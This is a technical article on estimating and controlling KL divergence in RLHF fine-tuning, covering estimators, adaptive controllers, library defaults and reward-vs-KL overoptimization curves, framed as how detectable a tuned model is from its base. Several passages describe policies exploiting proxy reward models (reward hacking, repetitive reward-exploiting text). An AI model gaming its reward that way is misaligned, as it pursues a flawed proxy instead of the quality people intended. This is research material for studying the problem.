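The log ratio ℓ, called k1, has the right average by definition, but it is often negative even though KL never is. Half the square of ℓ, called k2, is never negative but has the wrong average. k3 adds e^(−ℓ) − 1 to ℓ. The added term averages zero over samples from the tuned policy, so k3 keeps the right average, and it is never negative. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common method for training reasoning models, uses k3 on each token.

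The yes/no example, with a true KL divergence of 0.37 nats, gives these values:

| Estimator | Value for "yes" | Value for "no" | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 0.67 |

Here k2 is about 23% too low, and k3's standard deviation is no smaller than k1's. k3 does better than k1 when the policies are closer. Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions with a true KL of 0.005 nats. The standard deviation was 20 times the true value for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2's bias was only 0.2%. k1 would need about 40,000 samples to estimate that KL to within 10%, and k3 about 200. At a true KL of 0.5 nats, k2's bias rose to 25%, and k3's standard deviation was only slightly below k1's.

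For larger divergences, k3 can be much worse. Amini and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive film reviews, then sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. The average KL divergence was 6.76 nats per response. With one response per prompt, k1 gave 6.76 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while k3, applied to whole responses, gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. They trace the spread to rare negative reviews, which are far more probable under the reference policy than under the tuned policy, making e^(−ℓ) enormous. They attribute k3's low average to numerical instability. Applying k3 to one token at a time makes the ratios less extreme but doesn't remove the problem.

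The k1 figure also gives a rough check of the Gaussian assumption used earlier. If the figure averages over all 512 prompts, the log-likelihood ratio of a single response has a standard deviation of about 0.16 × √512, or 3.6 nats. The Gaussian formula, with a variance of 2K, predicts 3.7. The typical spread matches closely, but this doesn't test the tails, which determine the error rates when evidence is strong.

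Amini and colleagues propose an estimator based on the chain rule. At each position of a sampled response, both models give a probability for every possible next token. The estimator uses these probabilities to compute the exact KL divergence at each position, instead of relying on the one token sampled, and adds the results over the response. This method, known as Rao–Blackwellization, gives an estimate that is correct on average, is never negative and never has a higher variance than k1. In the film-review test it roughly halved the variance, with a standard deviation of 0.11. It needs no extra runs of the model.

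A developer measuring K should prefer k3, but a tester can't use it in place of the log-likelihood ratio. The tester's running total has to fall when the text comes from the reference policy, and only a total of k1 values does. A total of k3 values would rise whichever policy wrote the text. PyTorch's documentation page for a k3 function, *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, warns that the result no longer estimates KL in either direction if the tokens come from any source other than the policy being scored.

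### Estimating KL and reducing it

An accurate estimate of KL doesn't guarantee an accurate penalty, because training uses the gradient, which gives the change in KL for a small change in the model's parameters. Such a change alters both the log-likelihood ratio of each response and how often the policy writes that response. If code puts a KL estimate into the loss (the quantity that training minimizes) and differentiates it automatically, the resulting gradient includes only the change in the ratio, because the software treats the sampled text as fixed.

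Tang and Munos derive the gradient that each estimator produces when differentiated. Differentiating k1 gives a gradient that averages zero, so the penalty only adds noise. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the reverse divergence, KL(ρ, π). Differentiating k2 gives the correct gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) therefore combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. It also notes that all three become biased when the text comes from an older version of the policy, as it often does in large training runs.

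In the yes/no example, with a β of 0.455 and the correct gradient, the optimal policy outputs "yes" 90% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.37 nats. If the code differentiates k3 instead, with the same coefficient, reward and reference policy, Tang and Munos's formula for the optimum gives 82% and 0.22 nats.

Each token in a response changes the context for every later token, and so changes their divergences. Code that differentiates each token's divergence separately leaves out this effect, so even with k2 it computes only part of the gradient for the whole response.

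Ziegler and colleagues instead subtracted the estimate from the reward. The training algorithm then makes a response less likely when its penalty is high. Shah and colleagues tested both placements for k1 and k3 by training a 7-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems.

| Estimator and placement | Gradient of the response's KL | Training |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Correct on average | Stable |
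| k1 in the loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| k3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| k3 in the loss (as in GRPO) | Biased | Stable |

Of the two stable versions, k1 in the reward gave better results. At a β of 0.05, the 7-billion-parameter model scored about 6% higher, in relative terms, on mathematics tests and 19% higher on science questions unlike its training problems. Shah and colleagues also measured the reverse divergence during training and found it lower with k3 in the loss. For an auditor with a fixed false-alarm rate, the miss rate depends on the reverse divergence. But GRPO's penalty doesn't exactly limit the reverse divergence of whole responses either, because it adds up each token's reverse divergence on text from the tuned policy, and the true figure requires text from the reference policy.

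These differences may be small when the policies are close. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter model at a low KL divergence and found that the correct gradient and the k3 gradient gave similar rewards at each KL value. When they trained a model of the same size to imitate a much larger one, starting from a high divergence, the k3 gradient did little to reduce KL. So a developer can't infer K from β and the algorithm's name alone, and should measure it.

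### Clipping the log ratio

Rare responses with extreme log-likelihood ratios make the estimate noisy, so some code clips these ratios to the range [−τ, τ] for some threshold τ. Tang and colleagues prove that this reduces sampling error but introduces a bias that doesn't shrink with more data. Clipping high values lowers the measured KL, and clipping low values raises it.

The policy that prints a strange string once in a thousand responses, with a KL divergence of about 10 nats, is an extreme case. With a threshold of 20 nats, the string would add only 0.02 nats to the average, so the model would appear almost unchanged in the log.

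Tang and colleagues suggest a threshold that clips more values when there is less data. For 1,000 prompts with four responses each, at 95% confidence, their rule clips about 14% of the ratios. That may be a sensible compromise for keeping training stable, but a developer making a claim about detectability should also keep the original values, because the ones that get clipped may be the strongest evidence a tester could find.

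### Where the divergence falls

Measurements show that divergence is very uneven across a response, so the average per token is a poor guide to individual parts of it. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The team compared the base and tuned models' next-token distributions at every position in the tuned models' solutions to competition mathematics problems. In one tuned model, more than 98% of positions showed almost no divergence. In the other, trained with a method called DAPO that has no KL penalty and allows larger updates, the figure was more than 83%.

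On average the divergence was highest near the start of a response, fell through the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team suggests that the early changes involve choosing an approach, and the late ones involve formatting the answer and deciding to stop. Individual responses varied a lot, with large divergences scattered throughout.

At most of the unchanged positions, the next token was nearly certain, as with digits and operators within a calculation. The more conservatively trained model changed mainly where the base model was uncertain, while DAPO also changed some predictions the base model had been confident about. Divergence depended more on context than on the particular word. The word "the" was among the most common tokens at high-divergence positions, yet the two models barely differed at most of its occurrences.

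The few changed positions had a large effect on accuracy. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the tuned model's choices recovered the tuned model's accuracy gains, and the reverse substitution removed them. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, changed many more positions.

These results use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and can't exceed 0.69 nats. The percentages are shares of positions, not of nats, and because KL has no upper limit, a few positions could hold even more of the KL total than the percentages suggest. Suppose a 10,000-token trace averages 0.01 nats per token and all of its divergence falls on 2% of positions. Those 200 tokens would average 0.5 nats each. A tester who read a few hundred tokens from a stretch that contained none of them would get no evidence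 about which model wrote the trace.

### Sampling temperature

All of these figures depend on how the model samples its text. Most systems divide the model's raw score for each token by a temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. A temperature below 1 favors the most likely tokens, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. In the yes/no example, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats at a temperature of 1, 0.63 at 0.5 and 0.13 at 2.

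Lowering the temperature can either increase or reduce KL. If the reference policy says "yes" 90% of the time and the tuned policy 99%, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduces the divergence from 0.07 nats to 0.01, because both policies then say "yes" almost always. No general factor converts KL at one temperature to KL at another, so a developer has to measure it again at the temperature that users or testers will have. The code also has to apply the temperature when it computes the probabilities. In an informal test, Hugging Face found that omitting this step made KL rise faster than expected and performance deteriorate.

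Many systems also exclude unlikely tokens from sampling. If the tuned policy can then produce a token that the reference policy can't, the KL divergence becomes infinite, and a single such token identifies the tuned policy as the source.

### Which count a tester should use

For a tester who collects separate responses, the right figure is the per-token KL summed over each response, averaged over the prompts the tester will use and measured at the tester's temperature. This is the K in the earlier formulas.

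A tester who reads token by token can add each token's log-likelihood ratio to the running total and stop partway through a response. The tokens depend on one another, but each ratio is conditioned on the preceding text, so the limits in Wald's test still hold. Dividing 4.5 nats by the per-token KL gives roughly the number of tokens the tester needs, provided that the divergence is fairly steady across the response. If most of it comes early, a tester who can request short outputs would learn more from the openings of many responses than from the same number of tokens in one.

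In a conversation, the total KL is the sum over the model's turns, each conditioned on everything before it. The user's messages add nothing, because the user would reply to the same text in the same way whichever policy wrote it. Ten turns at 6 nats each would give 60 nats. But a developer can't assume that a figure measured on opening prompts will hold for later turns, because both policies are then responding to a history that one of them helped write. The divergence might shrink as the reference policy picks up the style of the earlier replies, or grow as the conversation moves to subjects where fine-tuning changed the policy more. To measure it, the developer has to generate whole conversations with the tuned policy and score the same turns with the reference policy.

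## How KL targets are chosen and held during training

A developer can limit K by fixing β and accepting whatever divergence results, or by setting a target divergence and having the training code adjust β as the policy changes. Ziegler and colleagues did both in 2019, and many later settings are based on theirs.

### The 2019 controller

After each batch of responses, the training code measures the average KL divergence from the reference policy and compares it with the target:

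e = (measured KL − target) / target, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

new β = β × (1 + 0.1 × e)

If the target is 6 nats and the measured KL is 12, the relative error is 1, which the limit reduces to 0.2, so β rises by 2% in that update. If KL stays above 7.2 nats, β keeps rising at that rate and doubles after about 35 updates. Ziegler and colleagues trained their style models on two million continuations in batches of 1,024, or about 1,950 updates, so doubling β takes a little under 2% of a run. As KL falls from 7.2 nats toward the target, the increase per update shrinks, reaching 1% at 6.6 nats.

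The coefficient settles only when the measured KL matches the target. This made runs with different random seeds comparable, which is why the researchers built the controller. When runs share a target, one can't reach a higher reward simply by moving further from the reference policy.

The limit on the error keeps a single odd batch from changing β much, but it also makes the controller slow. KL starts at zero, so the controller begins by lowering β. If KL took 100 updates to come within 20% of the target, β would fall from 0.15 to about 0.02. If the policy then overshot the target, the controller would need roughly another 100 updates at the maximum rate to raise β back to 0.15.

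Hugging Face shows that the released code calculates the factor of 0.1 by dividing a step count by a "horizon" of 10,000. If the step count is the number of responses in the batch, a batch of 1,024 gives 0.102. A batch of 128 gives 0.0128, so each update can change β by at most 0.26%. With either batch size, doubling β takes at least about 35,000 responses.

### Where the targets came from

Besides the targets of 6 and 10 nats for the two writing styles, Ziegler and colleagues used a target of 8 nats in a trial where a sentiment classifier replaced the human labelers. For summarization they set no target and kept β fixed at 0.1 or 0.03, depending on the dataset. Comparing runs is a good reason to hold KL at a common value, but it doesn't favor 6 nats over 2 or 60. The trade-off they describe in choosing the value is that a policy that moves further from the reference earns more reward but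 writes less natural text.

For its style tasks, "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used a reference policy that was GPT-2 trained further on a collection of books and sampled at a temperature of 0.7. A tester who compared the tuned policy with the published GPT-2 at a temperature of 1 would therefore measure a different divergence, probably a larger one. Many later projects have the same complication because their reference policy has already gone through supervised fine-tuning. The KL budget doesn't count the changes made in that earlier stage.

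### An earlier rule that measures from the previous policy

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ziegler and colleagues used, and tested an adaptive penalty. After each update, their rule halves β if the KL divergence is below the target divided by 1.5, and doubles β if it is above 1.5 times the target. The rule can double β in one update, compared with about 35 under the 2019 rule. They chose the factors 1.5 and 2 by judgment and found that the results didn't depend much on them.

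"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" considers an adaptive rule for setting the KL penalty coefficient, β, because a single value rarely suits different problems, or even different stages of one problem. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, the adaptive penalty averaged between 0.68 and 0.74, depending on the KL target, while fixed penalties averaged between 0.62 and 0.72. PPO's better-known method, clipping, which limits how much each update can gain by changing an action's probability, reached 0.82.

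The KL in this rule compares the policy after an update with the policy just before it. The targets, 0.003 to 0.03 nats per action, therefore limit how much the policy changes in each update, not how far it ends up from where it started. Suppose a policy draws each action from a bell curve of fixed width, and each of 100 updates meets a target of 0.01 nats by shifting the curve's center. The policy ends where it began if the shifts alternate in direction, but if they all go the same way it ends 100 nats per action from the starting policy, because KL here grows with the square of the distance the center moves.

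Divergence from the reference policy is easy to confuse with divergence from the previous policy. Hugging Face's guide to the 2019 code says the controller uses divergence from the previous policy, but the 2019 paper uses divergence from the reference (initial) policy. The documentation for PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController*, which reimplements the same controller, also specifies the initial policy.

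### Library defaults

Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, from an older version of its widely used TRL library, turns on adaptive control by default, with an initial β of 0.2, a target of 6 nats and a horizon of 10,000. The target and horizon match those in the 2019 code for the style tasks, so a KL target that the researchers picked for 24-token continuations became the starting point for people training models on much longer text.

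If the code sums KL over the whole response, as the 2019 controller does, a target of 6 nats allows an average of 0.25 nats per token for a 24-token continuation, 0.047 for a 128-token answer and 0.003 for a 2,000-token one. A user who keeps the default for longer answers therefore sets a much stricter limit per token, perhaps without knowing it.

The PyTorch version supplies no defaults, so the user must choose the initial β, the target and the horizon. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* contains another copy of the 2019 controller. *PowerGenie* (2026), a paper on designing power-converter circuits, uses a variant that multiplies β by exp(α × (KL − target)), where α sets how fast β changes. It responds to the error in nats rather than the error as a fraction of the target, and keeps β between a floor and a ceiling. Once β reaches the ceiling, KL can stay above the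 target indefinitely.

### Missing the target

KL can exceed its target during training. When Hugging Face reproduced the 2019 experiments with a target of 6 nats, KL reached 17.5 in one run of a larger GPT-2 model, apparently because a difference between two implementations of the same optimizer made the early updates too aggressive. The controller can raise the KL penalty only after KL has risen, and by at most 2% per update.

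The adaptive controller's correction can also hurt training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained a 125-million-parameter model with the controller, and its reward began to fall partway through. They attribute this to the KL penalty growing large enough to dominate the reward. Without KL control, the model reached a higher reward at a much higher KL.

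The size of the penalty makes this explanation plausible. On the 2019 reward scale, where scores have a standard deviation of 1, a KL of 12 nats and a β of 0.15 give a penalty of 1.8 points. If β doubled while KL stayed at 12 nats, the penalty would be 3.6 points, and the policy could most easily improve its total by giving up reward and moving back toward the reference policy. But the comparison used one random seed. Zhu and colleagues also saw instability without the controller, so the controller can't be the only cause.

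de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024), in *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, added a check at the end of training. They used adaptive control, tried initial values of β between 0.2 and 0.4, and discarded any run whose final KL exceeded 20 nats. In their experience, higher values came with repetitive text that exploited the reward. Their cutoff is a rule of thumb about text quality, like the 2019 targets.

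### Small fixed penalties, or none

Developers have mostly moved away from adaptive control. Lambert's *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets* describes a return to small fixed coefficients, or to no KL term in many recipes for reasoning models. Hugging Face has since removed the adaptive controller from TRL.

OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), compared fixed KL coefficients by human ratings and found the best results at about 0.01 to 0.02, with poor results at both 0 and 2. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model of that name, gives a coefficient of 0.001 for one 32-billion-parameter experiment with responses of up to 32,768 tokens. *Config Explanation*, a documentation page for the training library verl, lists the same figure for GRPO. Another verl page, *Proximal Policy Optimization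 (PPO)*, says that the KL penalty in the reward is off by default in verl's PPO, though users can turn it on with either a fixed or an adaptive coefficient.

These coefficients aren't directly comparable. GRPO usually rescales the rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt, and common versions average the penalty over tokens, so a β of 0.001 in GRPO isn't simply a penalty 100 times weaker than the 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used.

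Many reasoning projects dropped the KL penalty in 2025. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate that model, lists Open-Reasoner-Zero, DAPO, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo among them. The Open-Reasoner-Zero team found that the penalty could limit the growth of response length. The Skywork-OR1 team tested the penalty on a 7-billion-parameter model and saw KL fall quickly toward zero while the score on a mathematics competition leveled off. Light-R1 and Logic-RL kept the penalty and also reported large improvements, so although the evidence shows that the penalty is often unnecessary, it does not show that the penalty is always harmful.

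The type of reward partly explains why some reasoning projects drop the KL penalty. These projects often use a program to check answers, and Lambert argues that rewards from such checks are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. This weakens one of the main original reasons for the penalty, which was to keep the policy where the reward model's scores were reliable. Dropping the penalty also saves memory and time, because the training code doesn't have to load the reference policy.

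Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, from TRL's 2026 documentation, sets the KL penalty coefficient β to zero by default and logs the KL divergence only if β isn't zero. A developer who keeps the defaults therefore has no record of the divergence, which is needed to estimate detectability, and has to compute it separately by scoring a sample of responses under both the trained and base models.

Lambert reports that the GLM-5 team removed the KL penalty "to accelerate RL improvement", and that the recipes for the Kimi models from K2 to K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for training agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set its coefficient β to zero. The training instabilities grew worse beyond ten turns of interaction and didn't appear below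 five.

In these long tasks, the main danger is a mismatch between the policy that generated the text and the one being updated, so developers limit this mismatch instead, for example by ignoring tokens on which the two policies differ too much. This is closer to what the 2017 rule controls than to a budget measured from the base model.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that, in models trained from scratch, GRPO collapsed without a KL term when the only reward came at the end of a task. That term measured divergence from the policy that had generated the batch, so the result is better evidence for limiting how fast the policy changes than for setting a budget relative to a fixed reference.

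Some restraint on drift remains even without the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues, who found that the penalty acted like early stopping, set it to zero for most of their reinforcement learning runs. They note that PPO's limit on each update still makes the divergence from the initial policy grow much more slowly. Lambert describes a public run of a 7-billion-parameter model with β set to zero, in which KL rose and then fluctuated while the reward climbed.

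### When the reference policy moves

Some developers keep the penalty but replace the reference policy during training. In the *DeepSeek-R1* experiment with a coefficient of 0.001, the team replaced the reference with the latest policy every 400 steps, or about every 205,000 responses at 512 per step. TRL has an option, off by default, to blend the current model into the reference policy every 512 steps. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) says that a penalty tied to the base model can block useful changes as well as harmful ones, which is a reason to replace or remove the reference.

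After training replaces the reference policy with the current policy, the logged KL measures only the drift since then, so it can understate the total drift from the original reference policy. The exact solution for the penalized objective shows by how much. If each round reaches the optimum, it multiplies every response's probability by exp(r/β). After i rounds, the total factor is exp(ir/β), which is the optimum for a penalty of β/i measured from the original reference policy.

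In the original yes/no example, with the same rewards as before and a β of 1, four rounds give these values:

| Round | Probability of "yes" | KL from latest reference (nats) | KL from original reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

The logged KL falls in every round while the policy moves steadily away from its starting point. The logged values total only 0.22 nats, so adding them up still understates how far the policy has moved. The gap between that total and the KL from the original policy can be much larger when there are more possible responses. If rewards were normally distributed across the reference policy's responses, each round would log the same KL, but the KL from the original would grow with the square of the number of rounds. Four rounds at 6 nats each would put the policy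 96 nats from the original.

Four rounds at β are equivalent to one at β/4 only at the optimum, and in practice the results can depend on which is used. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares reference resets with a schedule that keeps the original reference policy and lowers β to match the resets. The schedule did better than a fixed β but worse than the resets. The paper attributes this to each reset keeping the policy near a region where the reward model has already worked well.

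The right KL figure for a tester depends on which model the tester can compare against. An outsider with the original base model gets the evidence in the last column of the table, even if the KL in the training log is small. A developer who replaces the reference policy can still report the last-column figure by keeping a copy of the original and using it to score the final policy's responses.

### The old targets as a tester would see them

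The 2019 targets do have a fixed reference, so the earlier conversion applies to them directly. The error rates below come from the Gaussian formula. The last row uses the cutoff of de Langis and colleagues.

| KL per response (nats) | Use | Error, one response | Error, two responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Descriptive writing; older TRL default | 4.2% | 0.7% |
| 8 | Trial with simulated labels | 2.3% | 0.2% |
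| 10 | Cheerful writing | 1.3% | 0.08% |
| 20 | Cutoff for discarding a run | 0.08% | under 0.001% |

An ideal tester would usually recognize any of these policies from one response, and almost always from two. The exception would be a policy whose divergence came mostly from rare, extreme responses, but such a policy is unlikely in tasks where training changes the style of nearly every continuation.

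In the 2019 experiments, labelers compared continuations from the tuned and reference policies, and a majority preferred the tuned policy's text in 86% of comparisons for descriptive writing and 88% for cheerful writing. They were choosing the better text, not trying to identify its source, and they had no access to probabilities. But someone who guessed that the more descriptive or more cheerful text came from the tuned policy would usually have been right. At 6 nats, an ideal tester who saw one continuation from each policy would mix them up only about 0.7% of the time.

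An ideal sequential tester with 1% error rates is guaranteed to need at least 100 responses on average to distinguish the tuned model from the base only if the KL target is at most 0.045 nats per response, less than a hundredth of the old TRL default of 6. The 2019 controller would struggle to hold KL that low. If it averages the log-likelihood ratios of B responses, the relative error of its measurement is √(2/(BK)) by the Gaussian formula, where K is the KL per response. With 1,024 responses, that is 2% at 6 nats but 21% at 0.045, so noise alone could push the controller to its limits. The k3 estimator would reduce this noise considerably.

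## Reward curves plotted against KL

The KL targets used in practice came mostly from judgment and habit. A developer could instead look for the KL value at which further optimization stops improving the responses. This requires measuring true quality at many KL values, which is too expensive to do with human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human labelers. Their curves of reward against KL are the starting point for most later work on how much divergence is useful.

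### The experiment

OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model served as the gold standard. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, with the higher-scoring response in each pair marked as preferred. The researchers held out a tenth of these comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with both the proxy and the gold model.

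The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose and then fell. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 responses, according to a small proxy, was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. The best of 30,000 was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55. Results for single questions are noisy, and the smooth rise and fall appears only in averages over many questions.

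With d = √K, these formulas fit the gold reward:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to the data separately for each method and each proxy. This β isn't the KL coefficient. The gold reward is measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula has weaker support, because they tried several forms and kept the one that fitted and extrapolated best. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it is probably wrong for very small divergences, which a tester would need many responses to detect.

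### Where the curves peak

The gold reward peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β − β log d.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| √K at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold gain at the peak | α²/(4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| KL at which the gain returns to zero | 4 times the peak KL | 7.4 times the peak KL |

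(A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the highest best-of-n score, but that is the location of the peak, not its height.)

With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, with a gain of 1.25 standard deviations, half of what the straight line αd would give. The gain would fall to zero at 25 nats, though best-of-n would need about 200 billion samples per prompt to get there.

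Gao and colleagues connect the two constants to different faults in the proxy. If the proxy equals the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise, choosing responses with high proxy scores partly selects for high noise, so the gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy reward but never falls. This error lowers α. They attribute the fall in gold reward seen in practice, and so most of β, to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, a proxy might learn from ordinary answers that longer is better and continue to reward length after it stops helping.

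### Why the axis is the square root of KL

For a small change to a policy, reward grows in proportion to the change, but KL grows with the square of the change. In the yes/no example, raising the probability of "yes" from 50% to 55% produces a KL of 0.005 nats, and raising it from 50% to 60% produces 0.020. The second change gains twice as much reward and has four times the KL, so reward plotted against √K starts as a straight line.

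The square root also appears in an upper limit on the gain that holds for changes of any size. Let μ be the mean reward under the reference policy, and suppose the reward has Gaussian tails with standard deviation σ, meaning that for every t > 0

E_ρ[exp(t(r − μ))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2)

A Gaussian reward satisfies this with equality. Now define a comparison policy q that multiplies each response's probability under ρ by exp(t(r − μ)) and divides by a constant Z, so that the probabilities sum to one. Z is the average on the left above. KL divergence is never negative, so

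0 ≤ KL(π, q) = K − t(E_π[r] − μ) + log Z

Since log Z is at most t²σ²/2, rearranging gives

E_π[r] − μ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

This holds for every positive t. The right side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, so the mean gain is at most σ√(2K).

Mroueh proves this bound for both reinforcement learning and best-of-n, and points out that no algorithm can beat it, because it depends only on how rewards are distributed under the reference policy. If σ is the same for every prompt, the bound also holds with K averaged over prompts, because the square root is concave. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* that the bound can fail when rewards are heavy-tailed.

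A budget of 6 nats allows the mean reward to rise by at most 3.5 standard deviations, and a budget of 10 nats allows at most 4.5. Raising the mean reward by one standard deviation takes at least half a nat.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* that when the policy is the optimum of the penalized objective, the gain exactly equals the KL coefficient times K + K′, the sum of the two directions of KL. This follows from the solution given earlier, in which each response's reward is the KL coefficient times its log-likelihood ratio, plus a constant. The log-likelihood ratio averages K under the tuned policy and −K′ under the reference policy, a difference of K + K′. In the yes/no example with a coefficient of 0.455, the formula gives 0.455 × (0.37 + 0.51), or 0.40, which matches the rise in "yes" from 50% to 90%. For Gaussian rewards,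 K and K′ are equal and the gain is exactly σ√(2K), so the bound can't be improved.

### Reading the axis as detectability

√(2K) also measures how well a tester can tell the two policies apart from one response. In the Gaussian case described earlier, the response's log-likelihood ratio has means of K and −K under the two policies, which are √(2K) standard deviations apart. This separation equals the largest possible gain in units of σ.

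| √K | K (nats) | Separation, and largest gain in units of σ | Detection error, one response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 47% |
| 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 41% |
| 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 24% |
| 2.4 | 6 | 3.5 | 4.2% |
| 3.2 | 10 | 4.5 | 1.3% |

The horizontal axis of a reward curve can therefore be read as detectability. The slope compares two testers. One has the token probabilities and sees a separation of √(2K). The other sees only each response's gold reward, whose mean has shifted by the gain, so that tester sees a separation of gain/σ. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the detectable change that is improvement:

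share = gain / (σ√(2K))

If the reward and the log-likelihood ratio are jointly Gaussian, this share equals the correlation between them. For other distributions, this is approximately true when the changes are small. If a proxy's noise has the same variance as the gold reward, the proxy's correlation with the gold reward is 0.71, so a policy optimized perfectly against that proxy has a share of 71%. The share is a ratio of separations, and half the separation corresponds to a quarter of the nats.

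Best-of-n does well on this measure when it selects on the true reward. With Gaussian rewards, the best of 16 responses averages 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, against a ceiling of 1.92. The best of 1,000 averages 3.24, against a ceiling of 3.44. In both cases, more than 90% of the detectable change is improvement. As shown earlier, though, Gaussian detection errors like those in the table are only rough approximations for best-of-n.

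If gold rewards have a standard deviation of 1 within each prompt, the ceiling is a straight line with slope √2 in Gao and colleagues' units. Best-of-n achieves a share of this ceiling equal to (α − βd)/√2. This share falls linearly with distance d and is half its starting value where the gold reward peaks. Beyond the peak, the policy becomes easier to detect and its responses get worse.

The bound also limits how much a developer can raise the mean reward while keeping the tuned model hard to detect. To guarantee that a sequential tester with 1% error rates needs at least N responses on average, the developer must keep K at or below 4.5/N. Substituting that into σ√(2K) gives a maximum gain of 3σ/√N. With a guarantee of 100 responses, training can raise the mean reward by at most 0.3 standard deviations, and with 10,000 responses by at most 0.03.

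### The same detectability can bring different gains

Evidence suggests that a developer cannot learn from one experiment how detectable a policy should be, because the KL used for a given improvement depends on the method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement, and that overoptimization began at a higher KL. Best-of-n only selects among responses sampled from the reference policy, and its KL grows roughly with log n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the last, and without a KL penalty, KL grew approximately with the square of the number of steps.

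"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" notes that training can change a policy in ways that raise KL without changing the proxy or gold reward. A tester with the token probabilities can detect these changes. In the Gaussian case, where training shifts the mean and leaves the variance fixed, KL grows with the square of the shift's length, while the reward gain depends only on the part of the shift in the direction of reward. If that part is half as large a fraction of the total length for one method as for another, the first method needs four times the KL for the same gain.

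Monteiro Paes and colleagues estimated the best possible reward at each KL value from 10,000 reference responses per prompt, then measured how far each method fell short of it. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and responding safely to harmful requests. Best-of-n came close to the best possible reward throughout. PPO, GRPO and DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains on human choices without a separate reward model) fell well below it at every KL value tested, even though the researchers searched many settings and reported each method's best run. They used the same reward model for PPO, GRPO and the final scoring, so errors in a proxy can't explain those two methods' shortfall. Much of their divergence from the base model didn't raise the reward they were trained to maximize.

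The KL at which gold reward peaks also varies. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger proxy reward models gave smaller values of β, which puts the peak at a higher KL. For reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant across proxy sizes. The peak depends exponentially on α/β, so modest changes in that ratio move it substantially. If α/β rose from 2 to 2.5, the peak would move from 7.4 nats to 20. Policy size had less effect on the peak. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

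Fresh labels should also move the peak to a higher KL. Gao and colleagues consider a developer who trains a new proxy in each of k rounds while covering the same total distance d, measured in √K. If the fitted constants stay the same and the distances add up, the gold reward is βd log k higher than with a single round. The KL at the peak is also k² times as large, so four rounds would multiply it by 16. They expect this to break down when k is large, and they didn't test it.

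Overoptimization therefore does not start at a single level of detectability. The same KL value can be well before the peak with one reward model and well past it with another.

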